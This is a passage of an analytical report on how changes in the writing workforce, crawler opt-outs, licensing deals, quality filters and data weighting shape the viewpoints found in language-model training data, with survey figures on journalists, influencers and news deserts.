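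A senator who drafts an op-ed with a chatbot may still decide what it argues. Most of the flagged opinion pieces in the three national papers mixed human and AI writing, and Ansari and colleagues found that the AI-generated sentences in such pieces cluster near the beginning and are rarest at the end, where writers tend to state their conclusions. Many senators never wrote their own op-eds, so AI may be replacing their speechwriters. The number of articles may matter more for the balance of viewpoints. If a busy executive can produce a publishable article in an hour, editors will receive more articles by executives.

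### Self-published books

Writing a book used to take months of work, which limited how many one person could publish. That limit has almost disappeared in genre fiction. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu et al., 2026) examined the full text of 14,419 novels self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. In 20% of them, a detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI. None of the books included a statement about whether they contained AI-generated text.

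Those books earned 12.1% of sales during their first months, well below their share of titles. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. In seven of eight genres, books with no AI text released in 2025 earned less on average than those released in 2023. Other causes could have contributed, but revenue for human-written books held up best in fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest. If AI is responsible, it is reducing the income of authors who never use it, and some of them may stop writing.

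Readers can limit a bad novel's influence on other readers by ignoring it, but a training corpus that includes each book once gives a flop as much weight as a bestseller of the same length. American authors registered more than 3.5 million self-published titles in 2025, 39% more than the year before, and these made up 84% of all registered titles. A romance author known as Coral Hart reportedly used a chatbot to release more than 200 novels in one year under 21 pen names. A corpus containing those novels would appear to include 21 authors rather than one.

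A sample of romance, crime and fantasy novels provides little evidence about books on politics or history, and few developers could collect such novels by crawling the web, because Amazon sells them. But the sample does show what happens when publishing costs almost nothing and no editor has to approve the text, as is true of most websites.

### Companies, press offices and campaigns

The institutions that reporters used to cover now publish a lot about themselves. Public relations specialists far outnumber reporters, but nobody appears to have counted how many words they add to the web each year. A headcount may understate their output, because a press officer with a language model can turn one announcement into a press release, a blog post and a Q&A page in a morning.

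Press offices adopted AI early. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates AI's share of up to 2,000 press releases a month from companies and the United Nations, using a method fitted to text from before ChatGPT. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a related thesis, found that adoption was slightly higher in science and technology but followed much the same course on all the major services that distribute corporate press releases. This similarity suggests that the habit extends across the profession rather than being limited to a few firms.

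AI-generated text also enters articles that reporters write. Russell and colleagues describe a Calexico Chronicle article about a grant for greener school campuses. An AI detector judged the article human-written, but it contains an AI-generated quotation that someone had probably supplied to the reporter. A short-staffed newsroom that relies on emailed statements will print more such quotations.

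Advocacy groups and partisan operators are harder to measure. Some run sites that look like local newspapers but exist to promote a party or a cause. Web addresses don't identify them, since .org covers churches and software projects as well as campaign groups, and a partisan site can also use .com. Counting them would require matching a list of such sites and their owners against Common Crawl's index. These sites have clearly become cheaper to produce. Russell and colleagues found the Argonaut, a newspaper whose reporters were all AI personas and whose articles were all AI-generated. They don't describe it as partisan, but anyone with a political aim could set up a similar paper in every town that has lost its own.

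### Creators and volunteers

Advertising spending on creators has grown greatly in recent years, but much of it pays for video, so it is a poor measure of how much text they write. Visokay and colleagues' sample leaves out most social media, individual short posts and anything behind a login. It includes personal websites but doesn't separate them from those of small firms. The growth of newsletters and blogs as a share of public text is therefore unknown.

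Many creators use AI as well. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier research that found the rate of AI-generated text rose more than fifteenfold on the blogging platform Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora. The rise was steepest among authors with few followers. An independent blogger with a small audience may thus resemble the dog-walking service more than the star reporter who leaves a newspaper to start a newsletter.

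Volunteers have always written some of the most useful public text. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that AI can both reduce and increase their contributions. On Wikipedia, editing fell more for articles that overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT could say about the subject. On Reddit, a network of discussion forums, newcomers posted more about factual topics after ChatGPT appeared, possibly with its help. Experts posted less in some of the forums with the most loyal members, so a forum can stay busy even as the people who know the subject best contribute less.

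### Technical answers in private chats

Programmers asked 1,442 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. That is 99.3% below the 2014 peak. For more than a decade, the site was the main place where programmers answered each other's questions in public. Its archive of about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, which is still online, became a standard part of training corpora.

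AI is not the only cause of Stack Overflow's decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start to around 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, and Techzine reports that many users blame hostile moderators. The timing is clearer on a smaller forum for developers who use Ethereum, a blockchain platform. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, as *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports. But the most experienced users had already left, and their share of accepted answers dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. AI may explain the fall in questions, but not the earlier loss of experts.

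The easiest questions on Stack Overflow declined first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to grade the difficulty of a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Nearly all of the decline in easy questions was in popular topics, where AI had plenty of text to learn from.

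Han and colleagues' conclusion that complex knowledge has persisted holds only for its share of questions. The site received about 75,000 questions a month in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. If 15% of those were advanced, that was about 11,000 advanced questions a month. In July 2026, the total number of questions of all kinds was 87% lower than that, so the number of advanced questions would have fallen by at least 87%.

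The people who write the answers have changed too. Kim and colleagues sorted users by what they did in the year before ChatGPT's release and followed them for a year afterwards. Users who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers, while those who had mainly asked questions posted more. The second group's answers grew more similar to ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, although the site had banned AI-generated text, and the people asking accepted a smaller share of them than before. Even a human username on a technical forum is therefore weaker evidence than before that an experienced programmer wrote the answer.

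Most of the missing conversations have presumably moved to AI assistants. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) describes an annual survey in which the share of developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. A vice president at the company, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that the knowledge has not disappeared and that people have only changed how they find it. That is a fair description of the existing archive, but not of problems that arise with future software. When a programmer solves one of those problems in a private chat, nobody else can find or correct the solution.

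When questions move from public threads to private chats, differences of opinion disappear from public text along with the facts. A public thread might contain three competing answers, votes for each and a comment explaining why the most popular one is unsafe. A private chat usually contains one answer, and nobody else is there to object. The assistant's developer may still learn from the conversation. OpenAI, for example, trains on some text from people who use its products. Other developers can't see the conversation, and will have to rely more on manuals from software companies, which are unlikely to recommend a competitor's product.

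### When the medium changes and the author doesn't

A reporter might stop writing three 800-word stories a week, or 2,400 words, and start hosting a weekly 40-minute podcast. At 150 words a minute, each episode contains about 6,000 words. The reporter adds nothing to a text corpus unless the podcast is transcribed. A transcript would more than double the reporter's previous weekly word count, though much of the text may be banter and some of it would be guests' words.

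A reporter who moves from a newspaper to a newsletter still produces text, but without an employer's influence on its slant. A reporter who moves to a podcast mainly leaves a gap that other people's text will fill. In a third case, the reporter quits and a press officer becomes the only person writing about the town council. Only this last case clearly changes whose viewpoint the training data contains, but all three look the same in a count of newspaper jobs.

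Software can now transcribe speech well, so transcripts could close that gap cheaply. They reach a corpus only if the podcaster publishes them as web pages or a developer makes its own. A decline in written journalism could therefore overstate the loss of journalists' viewpoints from one developer's training data but not from another's.

### Writers who produce private training data

Some displaced writers may have joined the professionals AI companies pay to rate answers and write examples. There appears to be no public count of these workers, and many may also have other jobs.

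Writers hired by AI developers could never replace the lost public text by volume. If 1,000 of them each wrote 1,000 words a day for 250 days a year, they would add 250 million words, or roughly one part in 30,000 of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. But developers use much of this writing in post-training, where a small number of examples can have a large effect. A former reporter may therefore influence a model more through a week of this work than through a year of published stories.

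But this influence differs from a reporter's. A reporter chooses whom to interview and can print what the council would rather keep quiet. A contractor writing examples for an AI company follows its instructions about what makes a good answer, and usually has no reason to attend a council meeting. The company gains a skilled writer's judgment about clarity and accuracy, but no new facts about the town.

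## Which public text ends up in training data?

A page on the open web may never reach a language model. Its owner can refuse crawlers or put it behind a paywall, a filter can reject it, and a developer can give its source very little weight. These steps make up selection, the third link between writers' jobs and a model's values. Selection can change the balance of viewpoints when it removes a larger share of some kinds of text than of others. Reliable news sites refuse crawlers far more often than most other sites, so the mix a model learns from can shift even when the published mix stays the same.

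### Permission to crawl

Website owners use robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994, to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. Each rule names the crawler it applies to. For example, the lines `User-agent: CCBot` and `Disallow: /` ask Common Crawl's crawler to stay away from the entire site. A site can disallow some crawlers and allow others, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Many of these files also include Google-Extended, which *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists as a name that sites use to tell Google whether it may train its Gemini models on their pages. It isn't a separate crawler. If a site has no robots.txt, crawlers may treat the whole site as open.

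In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared the robots.txt rules of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. They selected the sites using Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that rates news sources for accuracy and political bias. They fetched each site's robots.txt from seven places around the world and searched it for the names of 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Including working sites without a valid file lowers the figures to about 58% and 7%.

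This gap is new. Copies of the same files in the Internet Archive show that 23% of reputable sites barred an AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. That share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%. Popularity doesn't fully explain the gap. Popular sites have more staff to maintain such rules, but reputable and misinformation sites also differ outside the 10,000 most visited sites.

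The rules are only requests, and a site can also refuse to send its pages to a crawler. To test for this, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. The results were much less lopsided:

| What the site does | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Bars at least one AI crawler in robots.txt | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Bars Common Crawl's CCBot in robots.txt | 48.3% | 3.1% |
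| Refuses requests labeled Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Refuses requests labeled ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |

Misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot's requests as often as reputable sites did, although hardly any of them mentioned it in robots.txt. The 60% and 9% figures therefore exaggerate the difference in what some crawlers can collect. The researchers did not run this test for CCBot, the crawler that matters most for corpora built from Common Crawl.

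Crawlers may also ignore the rules in robots.txt, though *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed them. Some site owners say otherwise. Reddit, for example, is suing Anthropic and says the company accessed its site more than 100,000 times after Reddit had asked its bots to stay away. Anthropic disputes the claims. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers to respect machine-readable opt-outs.

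Politically neutral news outlets bar crawlers most often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets in 2025 and found that 58.0% of neutral outlets barred GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The pattern was weaker across 15,200 websites of all kinds, which they classified by who had shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites that Democrats and Republicans shared in fairly similar numbers, 18.5% barred GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the sites that one party's supporters shared much more than the other's. Only 4.0% of shopping sites barred it, so product descriptions remain far easier to collect than news.

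### Platforms that decide for their users

Small sites rarely opt out of AI training, and for many that do, a hosting company made the choice rather than the site's owner. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that the share opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda then compared the opt-out files with the templates of companies that host websites and online shops. Settings that these companies had switched on for their customers accounted for 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic and between 15% and 20% in Poland, Hungary and Germany.

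Whether a site opts out depends largely on the default. The opt-out stays in force on 60% to 95% of a company's sites when the company switches it on for everyone, but at most 2.1% of owners switch it on when the choice is left to them.

Many creators write on a handful of platforms, so those platforms' policies on AI crawlers could greatly affect whose work ends up in training data. Medium announced in 2023 that it would block AI crawlers. A decision like that can remove the work of thousands of bloggers from future training data at once, whatever each of them would have chosen. A platform that welcomes crawlers can have the opposite effect, giving its writers' views more weight in the data than their share of readers would suggest.

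### What has disappeared from the archive

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the effect of these refusals in FineWeb, a public, cleaned collection of English pages from Common Crawl. Sources rated highly for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of its tokens in a 2020 crawl and 0.26% in a 2025 crawl, a drop of more than 40%. The share from sites with a strongly partisan audience rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. These last two figures are probably shares of the text from sites with a known political leaning, since partisan sites can hardly supply almost a third of the English web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that the refusals caused either change, and other text may have grown faster.

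Evidence from state media more strongly suggests that opt-outs change a corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, published in October 2026, collects 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, all from outlets that a government owns, funds or heavily influences. Some of these outlets, such as the BBC, are editorially independent. Among the English pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the increase since 2016 came in a jump that began in late 2024. At that point, the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. The researchers attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling.

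The 93% is easy to misread as a flood of propaganda. State media of both kinds made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the shares shows that controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The main change was the near disappearance of public broadcasters. (The study applies each outlet's 2025 rating to every year, and the ratings changed for some, including the agency that runs Voice of America. With ratings from 2022, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.)

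State media supply a far larger share of pages in languages with little other text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual collection, and controlled outlets account for 58.5% of those, or roughly one Uyghur page in ten. The state media share is 8.3% for Turkmen and 7.8% for Belarusian, but only 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese, which have much more other writing online. State media also supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but all of those pages come from independent broadcasters, so a high share doesn't always mean government control. Losing a few independent websites could noticeably change the balance of a corpus in a language like Uyghur, whereas in English it would take the loss of thousands.

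### Paywalls and licenses

In principle, a paywall keeps out crawlers as well as readers, though the New York Times accuses Perplexity, an AI search company, of taking stories from behind its paywall, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026). Government outlets and press offices seldom charge for access. Like robots.txt, paywalls therefore shift a corpus away from reporting that costs money to produce.

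Licenses can restore access to publishers' text. *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* (Guaglione, 2026) reported in January that these agreements typically allow an AI company to train on a publisher's text, often including paywalled text. But The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming less common in newer deals. These increasingly cover live access, which lets an AI product look up a publisher's latest stories while answering a question. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts deals that either provide live access or require the AI product to credit its source: two in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, with a projected 34 in 2026.

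Live access to a publisher's articles influences an AI's current answers but doesn't necessarily add anything to pretraining. Amazon's deal with the New York Times, reportedly worth $20 million to $25 million a year, covers both uses, but Le Monde's deal with Perplexity excludes training. In November 2026, Anthropic paid a news publisher for the first time (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). The deal, with the Associated Press, let Claude show live results on the night of the US midterm elections, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权*). Some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawler to push the company to negotiate, so part of the blocking may end once they are paid. Yahoo has since become the first company to take out a new collective license that pays publishers according to how AI answers use their work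 (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

Most publishers with AI licensing deals are large. News Corp, owner of the Wall Street Journal, has one with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years and another with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and the New Yorker, is the latest to sign with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Meta's partners differ in their politics and include CNN, Le Monde, Fox News and the Daily Caller, a conservative site. OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, according to Madhav Chinnappa in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options*. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, says in The European's *AI firms are paying millions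 for journalism* (2026) that training licenses go mainly to famous news sources and to companies with huge collections, such as Getty Images.

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media, publishers in languages other than English, and individual creators as "effectively absent" from the market. That is a little too strong for local papers that belong to a chain. Gannett's agreement with Perplexity covers more than 200 local titles as well as USA Today, although it is for search answers. An independent weekly or a newsletter about one town has no parent company to negotiate for it.

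A license also helps only the developer that signs it. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. OpenAI could therefore train on newspapers that are missing from a rival's corpus, and a university that relies on Common Crawl would have none of their new stories. This makes it risky to infer what is in a commercial corpus from a public one.

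### How a quality filter works

The GPT-3 filter, which favors pages that resemble books, Wikipedia and popular web articles, is a good example of the early approach. Gururangan and colleagues trained their copy of it on 240 million words of such text and another 240 million words from random web pages. From these the program learned a weight for each word and short phrase, positive if it was more typical of the first group and negative if it was more typical of the second. It scores a new page by adding up the weights of the words on it and converting the total into a probability:

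score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here each x measures how often a word or phrase appears, each w is the weight given to that word or phrase, and b is a constant. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. The program calculates the score from these frequencies without checking whether the text's statements are true.

To find out whose writing such a filter rates highest, the researchers scored 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores, though the individual effects were modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a score one percentage point higher, as was a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a college degree. A school in a completely rural county scored about seven percentage points lower than an otherwise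 similar school in a completely urban county. Together, the school and neighborhood characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

Subject matter had a much larger effect. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points, while doubling an article's length raised it by nine. A newsletter's chatty style would therefore hurt its chances less than being short or covering a low-scoring subject.

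The filter also did not separate reliable news from unreliable news. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score about 17,600 articles from outlets with high and low ratings for accuracy and found no significant difference between the two groups. If reliable outlets refuse crawlers more often, a filter like this does not correct the imbalance.

### How newer filters differ

Filters newer than GPT-3's often rely on a language model's ratings instead of resemblance to books and Wikipedia. FineWeb-Edu, a smaller collection drawn from FineWeb, is a well-documented example. Its makers had a language model rate the educational quality of about half a million passages from 0 to 5, then trained a cheaper program to imitate those ratings on the rest of the collection. FineWeb-Edu includes only passages that score at least 3. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that about 9.7% of FineWeb's text since 2022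 passes this test, up from 8.3% before.

The student newspaper results can't be applied to this filter, which selects for something different. A clear explanation of how zoning works should do well no matter who wrote it, while an account of Tuesday's zoning vote may do badly even if it is well reported, because it teaches little that is useful outside the town. Filters of this kind may therefore favor explainers over local news.

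Other developers filter text with hand-written rules. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde prepared the corpus for a model that covers 34 European languages. Among other things, Tilde removed pages with fewer than 50 words, pages with too many capital letters or digits, and repeated passages. These rules have no obvious political slant, but the 50-word minimum would exclude a two-sentence notice of a public meeting.

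Tilde also made openly political choices. It blocked web domains linked to Russian propaganda, then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups by topic. It deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which held about 5% of all Russian documents. Because this step removed documents by topic, regardless of viewpoint, it probably also deleted Russian-language articles that criticize the war in Ukraine. The choice is defensible when so much of the available text is propaganda, but it also leaves less writing by independent Russian journalists in the training data.

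### The weight of each source

Developers also decide how often a model sees each source during training. If source i contains nᵢ tokens and the model sees them rᵢ times, its share of training is

shareᵢ = nᵢrᵢ / (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …)

Suppose local news makes up 2% of the collected text. Showing it to the model three times and everything else once raises its share of the training data to 0.06 / (0.98 + 0.06), or 5.8%. A developer could do this to offset some of the loss when newspapers close or opt out.

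Tilde repeated text in smaller languages to give them a larger share of its model's training. It repeated its 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian to reach 22.9 billion, which raised Latvian from about 0.5% of the collected text to 1.1% of the text used in training. It did not repeat its 397 billion tokens of English. Tilde also trained the model on roughly equal amounts of every language during the first 7.5% and the last 25% of training.

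Each Latvian writer therefore had more than twice the influence that the amount of text alone would have given them. But repeating text can't add viewpoints that are missing from it. If most of the surviving text about a town comes from its press office, repeating it will mainly strengthen the press office's account.

### Why old text slows the change

Training data is likely to change slowly, mainly because developers keep old text. FineWeb combines crawls from 2013 to 2025, so a new model trained on it learns from a decade of journalism that newspapers might no longer be able to afford. Some of that text also appears more than once. Removing the copies that recur from one crawl to the next would shrink the state-media collection from 118 million articles to 58 million, so the average article appears about twice.

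Text can stay in training data after a site opts out of crawling. A robots.txt file sets rules for crawlers' future visits and has no effect on copies they have already made. More than 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu comes from pages that sites now bar Common Crawl from visiting.

A simple formula shows how much of a change in new writing reaches the corpus. If s is the share of new text, and all text gets equal weight, then

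change in the corpus = s × (average of new text − average of old text)

In the earlier example about council meetings, residents' objections appeared in 49% of the text when reporters wrote most of it and in 25% once press officers and newsletter writers had taken over. The new writing therefore mentions objections 24 points less often. The corpus as a whole changes much less:

| Share of new text in the corpus | Text that mentions objections | Change from before |
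|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.0% | none |
| 10% | 46.6% | −2.4 points |
| 30% | 41.8% | −7.2 points |
| 100% | 25.0% | −24 points |

If new text makes up 10% of a corpus, the mix of viewpoints in the whole corpus shifts only a tenth as much as the mix in new text. A corpus that starts with 90 units of old text and gains 10 units a year is 10% new text after one year and 30% after about four.

Developers can speed up or slow down this shift. If they train a model on the new text twice and the old text once, the new text's share rises from 10% to 18% and the drop grows from 2.4 to 4.4 points. Buying a newspaper's archive has the opposite effect, because it adds the old kind of writing. Courts could also force developers to discard old text. The Brazilian newspaper Folha, for example, wants OpenAI to destroy the models that use its work.

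Old text offers no such protection on new subjects. If a country introduces a new kind of rent control in 2027, there will be no reporting on it from 2014. Nearly everything a model learns about how the policy affects tenants will come from people writing in 2027 or later, and the full 24-point difference could appear in that part of the corpus within a year.

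## How do the new writers differ from the old?

Among American journalists who name one of the two main parties, Democrats outnumber Republicans by more than ten to one. Among news influencers with large followings, open conservatives slightly outnumber open liberals. These figures don't establish that public text will drift to the right as influencers gain ground on newsrooms, because researchers measured the two groups' politics in different ways and measured their opinions rather than what they published. The evidence is firmer for changes in which places get covered and how much original reporting gets done. All of this evidence concerns supply, the second link in the chain.

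### Journalists' politics since 1971

The best long-running record is the American Journalist, a national survey that academics have run about once a decade since 1971. According to Syracuse University's Newhouse School, the latest wave surveyed 1,600 journalists online in early 2022. Willnat, Weaver and Wilhoit describe that wave in their book *The American Journalist Under Attack* (2026).

The table below combines several reports on the survey. Fox News lists the party figures for 1971, 1982 and 2022, Pew Research Center's *The American Journalist* gives those for 1992 and 2002, and Indiana University's *U.S. journalists say they are less satisfied and have less autonomy* (2014) covers 2013.

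| Year of survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 35.5% | 25.7% |
| 1982 | 38.5% | 18.8% |
| 1992 | 44% | 16% |
| 2002 | 36% | 18% |
| 2013 | 28.1% | 7.1% |
| 2022 | 36.4% | 3.4% |

Democrats make up about the same share of journalists as they did in 1971. Republicans have fallen from a quarter of the profession to one in thirty, while independents have grown from 32.5% to about 52%. In a November 2023 Gallup poll of American adults, 29% identified as Democrats, 29% as Republicans and 40% as independents.

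Party labels probably exaggerate the gap. In the 2002 wave, a telephone survey of 1,149 journalists, respondents also placed themselves on a scale from left to right. 40% leaned left, 33% were in the middle and 25% leaned right. Only 18% were Republicans, so some of those who leaned right must not have called themselves Republicans. In Gallup's figures for the public, 17% leaned left and 41% leaned right. Journalists differed less from the public on issues than on labels. 65% of journalists wanted stricter gun laws, compared with 51% of the public, and 40% thought abortion should be legal under any circumstances, compared with 25%.

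Even so, a profession that is 3.4% Republican will have many newsrooms with no Republicans. If Republicans were spread at random, a staff of twelve would have none about 66% of the time (0.966 to the twelfth power). Conservatives who worry about this are often less concerned about deliberate slant than about what the staff of such a newsroom fail to notice, such as why a new rule annoys gun owners or a church school. A survey of journalists' opinions can't measure how often they miss such things.

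### Influencers' politics

Pew Research Center's *A profile of news influencers* describes 500 people who regularly posted about current events in 2024 and had at least 100,000 followers on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X or YouTube. Pew's researchers read each person's profiles, recent posts, websites and press coverage for an open statement of political allegiance, such as support for a presidential candidate. Overall, 27% were openly right-leaning and 21% openly left-leaning. On Facebook, 39% were openly right-leaning and 13% openly left-leaning, while on TikTok the figures were 25% and 28%.

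About 48% of the influencers declared no political leaning. If more than 56% of them privately lean left, left-leaning influencers outnumber right-leaning ones overall, which reverses the headline result. The American Journalist survey, by contrast, collects party affiliation in confidence, so it counts many Democrats who would never say so on a public profile because their employers discourage it. Pew's researchers would probably have found most reporters undeclared if they had judged them by the same public evidence as the influencers.

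Influencers are more open about their politics than journalists are, and many are openly conservative, while few people in newsrooms are Republicans. This comparison doesn't establish that the new writers are more conservative overall.

It's also unclear how much of these 500 people's work is public text that a crawler could collect. Pew Research Center's *America's News Influencers* analyzed 104,786 of their posts, but web archives like Common Crawl omit most social media posts. Press Gazette reports that 34% of the influencers host a podcast and 22%, or about 110, have a newsletter. The newsletter writers matter most for a training corpus, and their politics may differ from those of the other 390.

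Pew found that 77% of these influencers had never worked for a news organization, even as regular freelancers. Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* repeats that figure and adds an August 2025 survey in which 21% of American adults said they regularly got news from influencers, the same share as a year earlier. Only the audience figures were updated, so those on influencers' own politics still date from an election year.

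### Gender, age and education

Women made up 41% of journalists in the 2022 American Journalist survey and 30% of the influencers Pew studied. Of those influencers, 63% were men, a few were nonbinary, and Pew could not determine the gender of the rest. The gap was much smaller on TikTok, where 50% of the influencers were men and 45% were women.

Volunteer writers are even more likely to be men. *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (Hill and Shaw, 2013) reanalyzed a 2008 survey that put women at 12.7% of Wikipedia's editors. Women seemed less likely than men to respond, so the paper used a separate telephone survey to estimate how many women the first survey had missed and raised the figure to 16.1%. The Wikimedia Foundation's later surveys still put women at well under a quarter. In Stack Overflow's 2022 survey of about 70,000 programmers, roughly 92% were men and 5% were women, though the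 survey covered programmers in general, not only those who answer questions on the site.

Women outnumber men in several other groups of paid writers, including editors and public relations specialists, according to the US government's monthly household survey. Its data on technical writers are more limited, because the government doesn't publish percentages for occupations that the survey estimates have fewer than 50,000 workers, and technical writing is close to that limit.

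If volunteers and news influencers replaced paid editors, men would write more of the public text about news and software. But the number of public relations specialists, who are mostly women, is also growing, and Whateley notes in *There's a gender gap among news influencers on social media* that women dominate other parts of the creator industry. The gender split between subjects would probably widen, with men writing more of the text on politics and programming and women more of the text in other fields, though an average across the whole corpus could hide this completely.

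Age and education are harder to compare because Pew could not record its influencers' ages and didn't report their education. The 2013 American Journalist survey of 1,080 full-time journalists found a median age of 47, up six years since 2002, and 92% had at least a bachelor's degree. Among adults under 30, 38% regularly get news from influencers, compared with 8% of those 65 and over, but influencers with young audiences aren't necessarily young themselves. Creators are probably less educated on average than journalists, since they need no degree to start publishing, but there seems to be no good survey to confirm this.

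Racial and ethnic minorities made up 18% of journalists in 2022, but 42.2% of the American population in 2020. Pew could not code race for influencers either, so nobody knows whether they reflect the population's racial makeup more closely than journalists do.

### Places that lose their reporters

A county that loses its last newspaper may still appear in training data, but mostly through the words of people who don't live there. In October 2026, researchers at Northwestern University's journalism school counted 238 US counties with no professional local news source, which they call news deserts. The Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that this was 26 more than a year earlier, the largest annual increase in at least five years of records, and that most of the new news deserts are in the Midwest. American publishers closed 170 newspapers between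 July 2025 and August 2026.

Illinois lost 30 of them. Five counties along a 130-mile stretch in the south of the state now have essentially no local journalism. The nearest regional paper, the Southern Illinoisan, has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, a former reporter there, says nobody routinely gets to the distant counties.

Metzger (2025), in *The State of Local News 2025*, compared the previous year's 212 news deserts with the country as a whole:

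| | News deserts | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Median household income | $61,595 | $77,719 |
| Adults with a bachelor's degree | 20.5% | 36.2% |
| Median age | 43.5 | 39.2 |
| People below the poverty line | 16.4% | 12.5% |

Almost 80% of these counties are mainly rural. *In News Deserts, Trump Won in a Landslide* (Farhi and Volk, 2024) found that Donald Trump carried about nine in ten of these counties in 2024. Hardly any journalists are Republicans, but a reporter who lives in a conservative county still quotes its residents and writes about what matters to them. Losing that reporter can mean less text about conservative communities, even if the reporter was a Democrat.

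Almost 70% of the roughly 3,500 newspapers that have disappeared since 2005 were in mainly urban counties. Many were suburban weeklies that large chains merged together. A suburb seldom becomes a news desert because it usually has another outlet nearby, but reporting on its schools and council can fall as sharply as in a rural area. Urban closures probably remove more text from training data overall, while rural closures are more likely to leave a place with no independent coverage.

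New outlets seldom open where old ones close. The Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) mentions 287 local news startups since 2022, including 75 in the past year. In Metzger's data, more than 90% of digital-only local sites were in metropolitan counties. Public radio reaches more widely, with signals in 82% of news deserts, but its programs may include little about those counties.

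The number of local websites also overstates the amount of local reporting. The Patch network had more than 11,000 local sites in 2025, up from just under 2,000 a year earlier, but Metzger found original local reporting on only 535 of them. Nearly all the others were newsletters that collected news from elsewhere. A crawler would find Patch pages for thousands of towns but might collect no original reporting from those towns.

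### Spanish-language reporting

Spanish-speaking readers in the United States are losing local reporters too. McClatchy, for example, laid off all the writers at El Nuevo Herald in Miami. It is unclear how widespread these losses are. Metzger counted more than 650 ethnic and foreign-language news outlets in 2025, but that total doesn't show how many publish in Spanish or how many reporters each has.

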